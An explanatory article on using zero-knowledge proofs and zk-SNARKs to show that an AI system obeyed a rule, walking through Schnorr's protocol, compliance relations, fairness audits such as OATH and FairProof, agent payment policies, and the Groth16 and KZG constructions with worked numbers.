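# Simulated and full zero-knowledge proofs that an AI system obeyed a rule

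## What a zero-knowledge proof promises, and two meanings of "simulated"

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic procedure that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The idea dates from the mid-1980s, and it is appealing for overseeing AI.

Suppose a company sells answers from a language model and promises to follow a rule that no answer goes out unless a filter, a small neural network, has scored it below a stated level of harmfulness. A regulator wants to check that the company kept this promise. The company won't share the filter's weights (the numbers that determine what a network computes) because they are a trade secret, and it isn't allowed to share the conversations because they are its users' private data. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) describes the same problem between AI agents that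 work for different departments of a firm. An agent can send the raw data, which exposes too much, or it can say that it has checked the data and all is well, which nobody can verify.

### The terms

In the example, the company is the prover, the party that makes a proof, and the regulator is the verifier, the party that checks it. The statement is the public claim that the prover wants to prove. It must be precise, such as "The filter with fingerprint F, run on the answer with fingerprint A, gave a score below 0.2", rather than "Our system is safe". The witness is the private data that makes the statement true. Here it consists of the filter's weights, the text of the answer and every intermediate number in the calculation.

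The fingerprints are commitments, which are short values computed from the data and usually some randomness. Nobody should be able to recover the data from a commitment, and the company should be unable to find other data that fits it. Without the second guarantee, the company could wait for the regulator's question and then choose weights that gave a convenient answer.

The arithmetic takes place in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing (except by zero) always gives another number in the set. The usual example is the integers modulo a prime, where only the remainder after division by the prime counts. Modulo 23, for instance, 8 × 4 is 9, because 32 divided by 23 leaves 9. Nothing needs rounding, and because results wrap around, you can't tell from a number's size how it was calculated.

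Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, set out what such a procedure must guarantee. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both parties follow the procedure, the verifier accepts, except perhaps with negligible probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability, whatever the prover does. Their definition of soundness covers even provers with unlimited computing power. Many practical systems guarantee soundness only against provers with bounded computing power, which is the sense that matters for AI providers. In either version, the verifier need not trust the prover's software or even know what program the prover runs. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the verifier need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

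The remaining property is zero knowledge, which means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. "Learns nothing" is hard to define, so a worked example helps.

### A proof small enough to do by hand

*Efficient Signature Generation by Smart Cards* (Schnorr, 1991) describes a protocol that lets a smart card identify itself to a terminal by showing that it holds a secret key, without sending the key. The protocol has one secret and one equation, and *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations* (Orrù and Yun, 2026), a working draft for an internet specification, still uses it as the simplest case. The small numbers below come from Gopalakrishna.

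Modulo 23, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1, after which they repeat. So 2 has order 11, and exponents can be reduced modulo 11. The prover's secret is x = 7, and the public value is y = 2⁷ = 128 ≡ 13 (mod 23). The prover claims to know an exponent x for which 2ˣ ≡ 13 (mod 23).

1. The prover picks a random number for this run only (a nonce), w = 3, and sends the first message a = 2³ = 8.
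2. The verifier picks a random challenge, e = 5.
3. The prover sends the response z = w + ex = 3 + 35 = 38, which is 5 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2ᶻ = a · yᵉ modulo 23. On the left, 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. On the right, 13⁵ leaves 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 leaves 9 again. The verifier accepts.

(Orrù and Yun call the first message a "commitment" too, since it fixes the nonce much as a fingerprint fixes the weights.)

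Completeness follows from algebra, since 2ᶻ = 2ʷ⁺ᵉˣ = 2ʷ · (2ˣ)ᵉ = a · yᵉ. The verifier can check that 2ᶻ equals a · yᵉ using only public numbers.

Anybody can look up the secret in the list above because it has only eleven powers. Schnorr asked for an order of at least 2¹⁴⁰ and a modulus of at least 2⁵¹², and warned that the modulus might soon have to be larger. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponent from the public value when the numbers are large enough and well chosen. Recovering the exponent is called the discrete logarithm problem, and the protocol's security depends on its difficulty.

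Ordinary soundness is useless here because an exponent that turns 2 into 13 exists whether or not the prover has seen it. The verifier wants to know that the prover *has* the exponent. The filter raises the same problem. If the fingerprint is much shorter than the weights, a great many sets of weights will typically share it, so the verifier would learn almost nothing from the claim that suitable weights exist.

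Knowledge soundness closes this gap by requiring that a prover who can pass the check with more than negligible probability must know a witness. To cryptographers, "know" means that someone who could run the prover as a program, rewind it and run it again could compute the witness from its answers. If we rewind the prover in the run above to the moment after it sent 8 and give it the challenge 6 instead of 5, its response is 3 + 42 = 45, which is 1 modulo 11. The challenges differ by 1 and the responses by 1 − 5 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. Dividing the difference in responses by the difference in challenges gives the secret, 7.

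Schnorr proved this. If the challenge has t binary digits, a cheat who guesses it in advance succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵗ. Anyone who could succeed with more than twice that probability would in effect have a way to compute the discrete logarithm. By the same arithmetic, an honest prover who answers two different challenges with the same nonce reveals the secret, so Orrù and Yun require fresh, single-use randomness for every run.

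### A transcript made without the secret

Schnorr argued informally that the verifier learns nothing about the secret 7 because the nonce masks it in the response, but he admitted that this was not rigorous. The rigorous argument shows that someone who doesn't know the secret can write down a record of the conversation that passes the check.

The simulator works backwards. It chooses the challenge and the response first, say e = 4 and z = 2, and then solves the verifier's equation for the first message, which is 2² divided by 13⁴. Modulo 23, 13⁴ is 18, and dividing by 18 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 18 × 9 = 162, which leaves a remainder of 1. The first message is therefore 4 × 9 = 36, which is 13 modulo 23. It matches the public value by coincidence, because the numbers are so small. The calculation never uses the secret, 7.

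| | First message | Challenge | Response | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made with the secret | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2⁵ → 9 | 8 × 13⁵ → 9 |
| Made without it | 13 | 4 | 2 | 2² → 4 | 13 × 13⁴ → 4 |

The algorithm that does this is the simulator, and its output has exactly the same distribution as real transcripts. Suppose the prover draws the nonce, and the verifier the challenge, uniformly from 0 to 10. Then 121 different transcripts can occur, each with probability 1/121. A simulator that draws the challenge and the response uniformly produces the same 121 transcripts with the same probabilities, so no test could distinguish a simulated transcript from a real one.

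So whatever the verifier might work out from a real transcript, it could have worked out by itself from a simulated one. Goldwasser and colleagues write that what the verifier sees is something he "could have computed for himself". Their formal definition requires such a simulator for every verifier that runs in reasonable time. The simulated transcripts can differ from the real ones, as long as no efficient test can tell them apart.

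A definition of zero knowledge must allow for what the verifier already knew about the secret, so it can't simply require that the verifier be unable to say anything about the secret afterwards. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on the simulation technique, illustrates this with encryption. An eavesdropper may know before seeing any ciphertext that the message is in English, and the simpler definition would wrongly count that knowledge as a flaw in the cipher. Comparing what someone can compute with the ciphertext and without it excludes this prior knowledge.

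A passing transcript shouldn't convince the verifier on its own, because anyone can produce one. A live run is convincing because the prover has to send the first message before the verifier picks the challenge. Suppose a cheat sends 13, hoping for the challenge 4 with the response 2 ready, and the verifier picks 5 instead. The right side of the check is now 13 × 13⁵, which leaves a remainder of 6, while the prepared response gives 4. To pass, the cheat needs the exponent for which the power of 2 leaves 6. The list of powers shows that it is 9, but with numbers of realistic size, finding it means solving the discrete logarithm problem. The cheat's chance of guessing the challenge is 1 in 11 in the toy version and 1 in 2⁷² with the 72-bit challenge that Schnorr chose for signatures.

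So the regulator has good evidence if it picked the challenges itself. A log of the company's session with another auditor gives it almost none, because the company and that auditor could have agreed on the challenges beforehand, or one of them could have written the log alone.

The argument also has a gap. The simulator picks the challenge first, so it imitates a verifier whose challenge doesn't depend on the first message. A dishonest verifier might compute the challenge from that message. With only eleven possible challenges, the simulator can keep guessing until it matches the verifier's challenge, but with 2⁷² it would need too many guesses. Schnorr therefore wrote that his scheme is not zero-knowledge in the strict sense. The simulator does establish a weaker property, called honest-verifier zero knowledge.

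### From one exponent to a whole computation

Schnorr, building on earlier work by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, put the devious verifier's move to good use by replacing the verifier's challenge with a hash of the first message and the text that the prover wants to sign. A hash function scrambles its input into a short, unpredictable value. The prover can now work alone but still can't choose the challenge first, because the challenge is computed from the first message. The resulting proof is non-interactive, a single file that anyone can check at any time, as a regulator reviewing last year's answers would need to do. To show that such a proof leaks nothing, cryptographers usually treat the hash as an ideal random function and let the simulator set its outputs, which no real prover can do.

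Zero-knowledge proofs can in principle cover claims about a neural network, not only claims about a secret exponent. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that, if secure encryption exists, every statement in the class NP has a zero-knowledge proof. Roughly, these are the statements that anyone holding the witness can check in reasonable time. The claim about the filter is one of them, since a person who had the weights and the answer could run the filter and look at the score.

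That result guarantees that a proof exists, but not that it is short. A proof is succinct if it is small and quick to check even when the computation behind it is large. Gopalakrishna compared methods for proving a simple statement, that a hidden number lies between 0 and 2³². A proof built from Schnorr-style pieces, one for each binary digit, was 28.3 kilobytes and took 766 milliseconds to check. With Bulletproofs, a more compact system, the proof was 608 bytes and took about 1 millisecond to check. Bulletproofs are short but not fully succinct, because the checking time rose with the size of the number, from 0.42 milliseconds at 8 binary digits to 1.78 at 64. A zk-SNARK is a short, non-interactive zero-knowledge proof that the prover knows a witness for a statement, and it is the kind of proof that most proposals for AI compliance involve.

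### "Simulated" in a prototype

Software developers use "simulated" differently. For them, a simulated proof is a placeholder in the format of a proof, used in a prototype where the cryptography is supposed to go later. This is reasonable because real proofs are slow to build and run, and a team may want to test the rest of the system first.

Gopalakrishna's paper describes two similar practices. The evaluation of the Aegis Protocol, an earlier proposal for securing AI agents, drew its proof times from a probability distribution instead of timing a running prover. Gopalakrishna's own system includes a mock authority for attestation, the signed report by which secure hardware certifies which program it is running. This stand-in does no harm because he labels it plainly. Anyone can derive its signing key, so he writes that it establishes no security property, only that the messages and checks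 work in the right order.

The simulator's transcript satisfies the verifier's real equation, and its existence shows that honest proofs leak nothing. A stand-in proof in a prototype may not satisfy any equation, and it is not evidence about leakage or truth. Both can be produced without a witness, so neither is evidence that a witness exists. The transcript 13, 4, 2 was calculated without using the number 7, and a program can produce a stand-in proof without reading the filter's weights. When the regulator receives a file labelled "proof", it has to ask whether the company could have made the same file without running the filter.

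## Turning a rule into a statement that can be proved

The regulator can't answer that question until somebody has defined exactly what the file is supposed to prove. In Schnorr's protocol, the claim was a single equation, 2ˣ ≡ 13 (mod 23). A claim such as "the filter approved this answer" must be expressed just as exactly, as a test that a computer can run on the public and private values and that either accepts or rejects them. Cryptographers call such a test a relation.

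### The compliance relation

When an AI provider claims that one output of its model obeyed a rule, the public values are a commitment to the model's weights, a hash of the rule, and either the output or a commitment to it. The witness contains the weights, the input, every intermediate value in the calculation and the randomness that went into the commitments. The relation accepts only if

- the weights match their commitment,
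- the model with those weights, run on that input, gives that output, and
- the output satisfies the rule with that hash.

In the filter example, the model is the filter, its input is the answer the company sent, and its output is the score. The regulator cares about one particular answer, so the public values must also include a commitment to that answer, and the relation must check that the input matches the commitment.

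*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same form to describe a family of audit systems. In these systems, the public values are commitments to the model and its training data, together with the dataset on which the auditor tests the model. The relation accepts if the commitments match and a yes-or-no function, the certification predicate, returns 1. The predicate can check the model's accuracy, its fairness or how the company trained it, and an auditor can join several checks with "and".

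Without the hash of the rule, a company could prove its answers against a threshold of 0.9 and present the proofs as if the threshold had been 0.2. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes ZKMLOps, an auditing framework that addresses this by computing a single hash over the compiled test, the weights and any tables that the test uses. The hash is a public input to every proof. Any change to these components, even a recalibration, changes the hash and invalidates all earlier proofs.

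A simplified filter shows why the relation has to cover both the model and the rule. Suppose the filter scores an answer as 3a + b, where a and b count two kinds of suspicious phrase. The weights 3 and 1 are secret, and the rule requires a score below 20. An answer with a = 4 and b = 5 scores 17 and passes, while one with a = 6 and b = 7 scores 25 and should fail.

If the relation checked only the rule, the company would have to prove that a score was below 20, but not that the score was computed from the answer. It could write down 17 for the bad answer and prove that 17 is less than 20. Letting the company choose new weights for each proof would be hardly better, because every answer scores 0 when both weights are 0.

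If the relation checked only the model, the result would be a proof of inference, which shows that a committed model produced a given output from a given input. The company can make one for the score of 25 as easily as for 17. If the score is public, the regulator can see for itself that 25 isn't below 20, but if the score is hidden behind a commitment, the regulator learns only that the company computed it correctly.

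The revised version of ZKMLOps proves only inference. Scaramuzza and colleagues take the example of a bank that must show an auditor that its approved model computed a credit score from approved data. Only a Merkle root of the approved inputs, a single hash that stands for the whole list, is public, and the bank proves that its input is on the list. If the declared model produced the score, the workflow returns "compliant". The proof does not show whether the score was fair or the model was any good. Scaramuzza and colleagues expect the auditor to combine the proof with the rest of the regulatory checklist, and they leave audits of fairness and robustness to future work.

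Tying an output to a known model is still useful. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, point out that customers who use a model through an online interface can't tell which version they are getting, and it may be cheaper to run than the one they paid for. Luck and colleagues imagine an insurer that passes an audit with one model and then decides claims with another. If the auditor has published a commitment to the audited model, each customer can ask for a proof of inference against that commitment, which the insurer can't produce using a different model.

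### Rules about one output

The simplest kind of rule puts a bound on a single output, for example "the recommended dose is at most 40 milligrams". Gopalakrishna's test statement, that a hidden number lies between 0 and 2³², was also a bound.

Even this takes care, because "at most" has no natural meaning in a finite field. Modulo 23, the number 20 is also −3, so it is unclear whether 20 is larger or smaller than 2. The usual remedy is to prove that a difference is small. To show that a dose d is at most 40, the prover shows that 40 − d fits into six binary digits, meaning it lies between 0 and 63. A dose of 25 gives 15, which fits. A dose of 45 gives −5, which in a field with a large prime p becomes p − 5, too large for six digits. A similar check on d excludes negative doses.

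The rule in the running example, that a safety classifier's score must stay below a threshold, ends in the same comparison. The harder part is the calculation before it, because the relation must contain every step the classifier performs, including each multiplication. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) defines the models it audits in a similar way, as functions that produce a score and then convert it to a yes or a no, though its examples concern loan decisions rather than harmless answers. Its method works with any classifier of this form for which someone can supply a proof of inference, so in principle it would work with the safety classifier.

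A proof about one answer doesn't show that the company kept its promise that *no* answer goes out unless the filter has passed it. The company could give valid proofs for a thousand answers that passed and never mention one it sent that didn't. So either every user must demand a proof, or the regulator needs a record of the answers that the company can't edit.

### Rules about a dataset or a region of inputs

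Other rules concern how a model behaves across many inputs, and fairness is the most studied. One common definition is demographic parity, which compares how often two groups receive a positive decision. For a public threshold t, Luck and colleagues write it as

|k₀/n₀ − k₁/n₁| ≤ t,

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups and k₀ and k₁ are the numbers of positive decisions in them. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 applicants in one group and 45 of 90 in the other. The rates are 0.6 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.1, which is acceptable if t is 0.12. To avoid fractions, a programmer can multiply both sides by 100 × 90 and check that |60 × 90 − 45 × 100|, which is 900, is at most 0.12 × 9,000, which is 1,080. The relation also has to contain all 190 runs of the model. Otherwise the company could invent the counts.

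In 2024, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, extended this approach to rules about private training data. Their system, ZkAudit, works in two stages:

1. The provider publishes commitments to its training examples. It trains the model by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples, and makes zk-SNARKs showing that it computed each adjustment correctly. It then publishes a commitment to the final weights.
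2. An auditor sends a function of the data and the weights. The provider returns the result with a proof that it ran the function on the same data and weights as in training.

The function can be anything computable. A censorship audit of a film recommender estimated an item's rank to see whether the system had pushed it down. An estimate to within 5% cost $0.42 in computing time, and one to within 1% cost $10.59. A copyright audit, which cost $108, checked that no image in a training set of 1,020 flower photographs had features too similar to those of a rights holder's image. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, compared two training runs of the recommender to measure the effect of changing its inputs or settings.

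Training takes the most computation to prove. Proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds for MobileNet v2, a compact image classifier, depending on the numerical precision. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues carried out complete training runs but only estimated the cost of proving them. Progress since then seems to have been gradual. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) still describes researchers as beginning to formalise and prototype proofs of training, and rates these as substantially harder than proofs of inference.

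A provider can also cheat on a proof about a dataset if it sees the test data before it commits to a model, because it can prepare the model for exactly those cases. Luck and colleagues trained models that reached over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data from the same distribution, without breaking any cryptography.

OATH, designed in 2024, avoids this by measuring fairness on the queries that real customers send. The provider first proves that its model is fair on a calibration dataset. It then answers customers without attaching a proof of inference, while each customer gives the auditor a commitment to the query so that the provider can't change the record. Afterwards the provider proves to the auditor that the certified model produced a random sample of the answers, and that the model was fair across the recorded queries. The sample stays roughly the same size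 however many queries there are. Collecting commitments from customers also suggests a way to close the gap in the filter example, because the company would no longer control the list of answers that the regulator can check.

Franzese and colleagues reported 0.23 seconds of customer-facing time per query for every model they tried. The offline audit added an average of 0.0051 seconds per query for logistic regression (a simple weighted formula) and 9.7 seconds for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters. OATH uses interactive proofs, so only the auditor who took part has reason to trust its record.

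Later work has mostly supported OATH's design. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine audit systems and found six at least partly vulnerable to prepared data. OATH was not one of the six, though its lead author also co-wrote the review. However, *FairZK* (2025) reported a prover 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's in some cases, with both methods running on the same proof system and machine.

A rule about a *region* of inputs is harder, because a region contains too many points to test one by one. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) handles regions for small networks. Its rule is individual fairness, which requires that similar people get the same decision whatever their race, sex or other sensitive attributes. The certificate for a loan applicant is a radius. Anyone whose other details lie within that distance of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their sensitive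 attributes.

The method depends on the geometry of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into flat-sided cells and computes a linear formula inside each one. The algorithm starts in the applicant's cell and works outwards, always examining the nearest wall next, until it reaches a wall where the decision changes. The distance to that wall is the radius. The algorithm repeats the search for each combination of sensitive attributes and keeps the smallest radius.

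Proving all of this directly would take too much computation, so Yadav and colleagues reduced the work in two ways. The proof covers only the cells that the search visited, not all the cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. The prover also computes the distance to the infinite plane that contains a wall instead of the exact distance to the wall, which would require an optimisation solver. The plane is never farther away than the wall, so the certificate may understate the model's fairness but can't overstate it.

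On a dataset of German credit applicants, a certificate took about 1.17 minutes to make and was 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny. Franzese and colleagues report that FairProof takes about four minutes per query on a network with 130 parameters. *Probabilistic Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Network Robustness* (Han, 2025) builds on FairProof but replaces the exact search with random sampling, and tests it on synthetic networks. Sampling makes the proof more practical but weakens the claim, because a small region of unfair decisions could lie between the sampled points.

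The systems ran on different machines and proved different things, so the measurements below can't rank them.

| System | What the proof covers | Model and data | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKMLOps, from Scaramuzza and colleagues | One inference by the declared model | Logistic regression, 110 parameters, census incomes | 0.61 s or 0.41 s, depending on the proof system | 33.2 KB or 20.7 KB |
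| ZKMLOps | The same | Small neural network, 7,800 parameters, German credit data | 0.74 s | 20.8 KB |
| ZKMLOps | The same | MobileNet v2, 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, small photographs | About 7.8 s | Not given |
| ZkAudit, from Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one example | MobileNet v2, images | 47.5 to 328.3 s | 9.03 KB |
| ZkAudit | The same | Film recommender, MovieLens ratings | 3.2 to 23.8 s | 4.6 KB |
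| OATH, from Franzese and colleagues | Group fairness over customers' queries | Neural network, 42.5 million parameters | 9.7 s per query on average, offline | No file, since the proofs are interactive |
| FairProof, from Yadav and colleagues | Individual fairness around one applicant | Small ReLU network, German credit data | About 70 s | 43.5 KB |

The MobileNet result for ZKMLOps is a poor basis for estimating how long proofs for a larger network would take. Across the five versions tested, the number of multiply-and-add steps grew thirtyfold, from 60 million to 1.82 billion, but the proving time barely changed. Scaramuzza and colleagues attribute this to their tool, which pads each circuit's size to a power of two and gave all five versions the same padded size. They also ran each version only once.

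### Policies on an agent's action

When an AI agent books flights or pays invoices, a firm may want to stop a forbidden action before it happens. Gabbay (2026) proposes in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* that the agent attach a proof of compliance to each important action, and that the receiving system refuse any action whose proof fails. To make these proofs possible, he translates policies from logic into polynomials, which are expressions built by adding and multiplying.

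In his translation, zero means true and any positive number means false:

| In the policy | In arithmetic | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| s equals t | (s − t)² | The two numbers are equal |
| P and Q | P + Q | Both P and Q are zero |
| P or Q | P × Q | At least one of them is zero |
| s is within a range | 0 if it is, 1 if it isn't | The number is in the range |
| P holds for every row of a table | The sum of P over the rows | P is zero in every row |

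This works because no value in the table can be negative. Non-negative numbers add up to zero only if each one is zero, so one failed condition can't cancel another.

Take the policy "Pay at most 500, and only to recipient 3, 7 or 9". For a payment of 430 to recipient 7, the range check on the amount gives 0. The check on the recipient gives

(7 − 3)² × (7 − 7)² × (7 − 9)² = 16 × 0 × 4 = 0.

The policy joins the two checks with "and", so the total is 0 + 0 = 0 and the payment complies. If the recipient is 8 instead, the second check gives

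(8 − 3)² × (8 − 7)² × (8 − 9)² = 25 × 1 × 1 = 25.

The total is now 25, and the payment fails. A payment of 600 to recipient 7 also fails, with a total of 1, but a larger total doesn't mean a worse violation.

The argument that failures can't cancel holds for ordinary numbers, but not in a finite field. Suppose a policy has three equality checks and an action misses them by 1, 2 and 8. The squares add up to 1 + 4 + 64 = 69, so the action should fail. But 69 is 3 × 23, so modulo 23 the total is zero and the action passes. With a large prime this is unlikely to happen by accident, but a dishonest prover who controls the hidden values could look for such a combination. A compiler can prevent this by keeping each condition as its own circuit equation instead of adding them up. It can also target a proof system designed for integers, and Gabbay names Zinc as a possible choice.

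If the amount, the recipient and the list are all public, the bank can check the payment itself and doesn't need a proof. A proof becomes useful when, for example, the firm wants to keep its list of suppliers secret. The list is then part of the witness, and the public values must include a commitment to it. Without that commitment, an agent paying recipient 8 could supply the list 3, 8, 9, and the product would be zero.

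Gabbay sets no conditions on how the agent works inside, so his relation covers only the rule, not the model. That would be a serious omission for the filter, but it is reasonable here because the bank checks the exact payment it is about to make, and it doesn't matter which network proposed it.

For policies that involve longer calculations, the prover must also supply the intermediate steps. In Gabbay's example, the prover shows that 2² = 4 with a table containing the entries 2⁰ = 1, 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, in which each entry after the first points to the one it builds on. A table containing only 2² = 4 fails, although the equation is correct, because the entry points to a missing step.

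The proposed certificate would contain the proof, the action, its public data and identifiers for the policy, the compiler version and the proof system's settings. So far Gabbay has a design but no measurements, and lists testing the compiler and benchmarking the resources that proofs require among the remaining work.

### Why "do no harm" has no translation

The payment policy was easy to translate because it was already partly arithmetic. Translating "do no harm" into a relation would require a procedure that takes an answer and returns zero exactly when the answer is harmless. A nurse checking a prescription may need an answer that states the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and a person in despair may use the same answer to die. The procedure must return the same result for the same text, so it is wrong in one of these cases. Adding the rest of the conversation to the witness helps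 only if the conversation reveals what the reader intends to do. Any harm would also happen after the company has made the proof.

A company can replace the rule with a test that a computer can run, such as a score below 0.2 from a particular filter, a list of forbidden phrases or a ceiling on payments. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) observes that audits like ZkAudit's and OATH's are possible because somebody has specified them as ordinary computations.

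Researchers have already turned "treat people fairly" into more than one provable statement, so "proved fair" can mean different things. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns more than 40,000 and ignores sex. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, so the lender does well on the individual fairness that FairProof certifies. But if more men than women earn above 40,000, the same lender can fail demographic parity, one of the definitions that OATH supports.

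If a company claims to have a proof that its model does no harm, the regulator can use the hash of the rule to look up the rule itself, which will be something like a filter and a threshold. People have to judge whether that rule captures what they mean by harm, because the proof doesn't show this.

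## How a zk-SNARK proves the statement

If a computer can test a rule, a zk-SNARK can prove that a model obeyed it. A small example is a model with a single neuron. The neuron multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight, adds the products to a number called the bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative total with zero. The inputs are 3 and 4, the weights are 2 and −1, and the bias is 5. The total is 6 − 4 + 5 = 7, so the output is 7. The rule is that the output must be at most 10.

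The company keeps the weights and the output secret. It publishes the inputs, the bias, the limit of 10 and a fingerprint of the weights.

*Trust the Process* (Ganescu and Passerat-Palmbach, 2024), a paper on proofs for language models, divides the construction of most zk-SNARKs into three steps. The designer writes the computation as equations, finds an idealised procedure for checking them, and then uses cryptography to turn that procedure into one that real parties can run.

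### The neuron as equations

Each circuit equation is an algebraic condition over a finite field, and together the equations form the circuit. The field here is the integers modulo a large prime p, so −1 means p − 1. The weights are w₁ and w₂, and the other letters are intermediate values that the prover fills in.

| Circuit equation | With the neuron's values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ × 3 = u | 2 × 3 = 6 | Product for one input |
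| w₂ × 4 = v | −1 × 4 = −4 | Product for the other input |
| u + v + 5 = z | 6 − 4 + 5 = 7 | Total, including the bias |
| z = y − n | 7 = 7 − 0 | Splits the total into a positive part y and a negative part n |
| y × n = 0 | 7 × 0 = 0 | At least one part is zero |
| y = y₀ + 2y₁ + 4y₂ + 8y₃ | 7 = 1 + 2 + 4 + 0 | y lies between 0 and 15 |
| n = n₀ + 2n₁ + 4n₂ + 8n₃ | 0 = 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 | n lies between 0 and 15 |
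| 10 − y = m₀ + 2m₁ + 4m₂ + 8m₃ | 3 = 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 | The remaining margin lies between 0 and 15 |
| d × (d − 1) = 0, for each of the 12 digits d | 1 × 0 = 0 or 0 × (−1) = 0 | Every digit is 0 or 1 |

That makes 20 equations. ReLU needs several of them because it depends on whether a number is negative, and a finite field has no negative numbers. The equations instead write the total as one non-negative number minus another, where the product of the two is zero. The first number, y, is the output. If the total is 7, the only such split is 7 − 0, so the output is 7. If the total were −3, the split would be 0 − 3 and the output would be 0.

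The proof needs the equations for the digits as well as the one for the product. Suppose the weights were 5 and 0, so that the total was 20 and the neuron broke the rule. A cheat could write 20 as 0 − (−20). The product of the parts would then be zero, the output would appear to be 0, and the margin would appear to be 10. Only the equation for the digits of n would fail, because −20 doesn't fit into four digits when p is large. But modulo 23, −20 equals 3, which does fit, so the cheat would succeed in a field that small.

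The four-digit limit also restricts honest provers. If the total were −30, the output would be 0 and the neuron would obey the rule, but n would be 30 and the company couldn't complete the proof. A real circuit would use more digits.

The circuit must also compute the fingerprint of the weights and compare it with the public one. With Poseidon, a hash function designed for circuits, this takes a few hundred more equations. Without this check, the company could pick new weights for each proof, as in the filter example. The company must also hash some random data together with the weights. Otherwise an outsider could hash all 169 pairs of whole-number weights from −6 to 6 and see which pair matched the fingerprint.

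### From many equations to one

A proof system compresses all the equations into one statement about polynomials. *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016), which introduced the proof system now called Groth16, writes each equation in the form left factor × right factor = result. An equation that only adds numbers fits this form with a right factor of 1.

The neuron's two products are enough to show the method. Number them 1 and 2, and find the straight lines that pass through the left factors, the right factors and the results:

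- L(X) = 5 − 3X, which is 2 at X = 1 and −1 at X = 2
- R(X) = X + 2, which is 3 at X = 1 and 4 at X = 2
- O(X) = 16 − 10X, which is 6 at X = 1 and −4 at X = 2

Both equations hold exactly when L(X) × R(X) − O(X) is zero at 1 and at 2. A polynomial is zero at those points exactly when (X − 1)(X − 2) divides it without a remainder. Here,

(5 − 3X)(X + 2) − (16 − 10X) = −3X² + 9X − 6 = −3 × (X − 1)(X − 2).

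So the prover can state a single identity, L × R − O = H × T, where T is (X − 1)(X − 2) and H is −3. All 20 equations also reduce to one identity of this form, in which L, R and O are curves of degree at most 19 (the degree is the highest power of X), T has 20 factors, and H has degree at most 18.

Suppose the prover claims that −1 × 4 is −5. The results then lie on the line 17 − 11X, and L × R − O becomes −3X² + 10X − 7. That expression is 1 at X = 2, so no polynomial H can make the identity true. If the prover keeps H = −3 anyway, the two sides differ by X − 1 and agree only at X = 1. At X = 10, for example, the left side is −207 and the right side is −216.

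The verifier can therefore test the identity at one random point. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree on at most d points, because their difference is a non-zero polynomial of degree at most d and so has at most d roots. In a field of p elements, the probability that they agree at a random point is at most d/p. For polynomials of degree 2²⁰, about a million, in a field of about 2²⁵⁴ elements, this bound is 2²⁰/2²⁵⁴ = 2⁻²³⁴, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁰. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) applies the same argument to the matrix products in a large language model.

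A value that appears in several equations must also be the same in all of them. Otherwise, the prover could use 6 for u in the product and another number in the total. Groth ensures this by giving every value its own fixed polynomials, which record where the value appears. The weight w₁ appears as the left factor of equation 1 and nowhere else in the pair, so its left polynomial is 2 − X, which is 1 at X = 1 and 0 at X = 2. The left polynomial for w₂ is X − 1. The left side is therefore w₁(2 − X) + w₂(X − 1), which is 5 − 3X when the weights are 2 and −1. The prover chooses only the values, and it must use the same ones to build L, R and O.

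### Committing to a polynomial

The prover needs to commit to its polynomials before it learns the random point, and later prove their values at that point. If it learned the point first, it could choose polynomials that happened to agree there. It can't send L to the verifier, because L(1) is the secret weight 2.

*Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications* describes a method that many proof systems use, usually called KZG after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. It hides numbers in exponents, as Schnorr's protocol does, but in groups made from elliptic curves. Here [a] means the group element that hides the number a. Anyone can combine [a] and [b] into [a + b], or turn [a] into [5a], without knowing a or b. A function called a pairing also lets anyone check one multiplication of hidden numbers, for example whether a × b equals c, using only [a], [b] and [c].

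For the polynomial L(X) = 5 − 3X, the method works as follows.

1. A setup procedure picks a random secret number τ, publishes [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on up to the highest degree that anyone will need, and destroys τ.
2. The prover combines the published elements into the commitment [5 − 3τ]. It never learns τ.
3. The verifier asks for the value at X = 10. The prover answers −25.
4. The prover subtracts this value from L and divides by X − 10. Since 5 − 3X + 25 = −3(X − 10), the quotient is −3, and the prover sends [−3].
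5. The verifier uses a pairing to check that L(τ) + 25 equals −3 × (τ − 10), although it knows neither τ nor L(τ).

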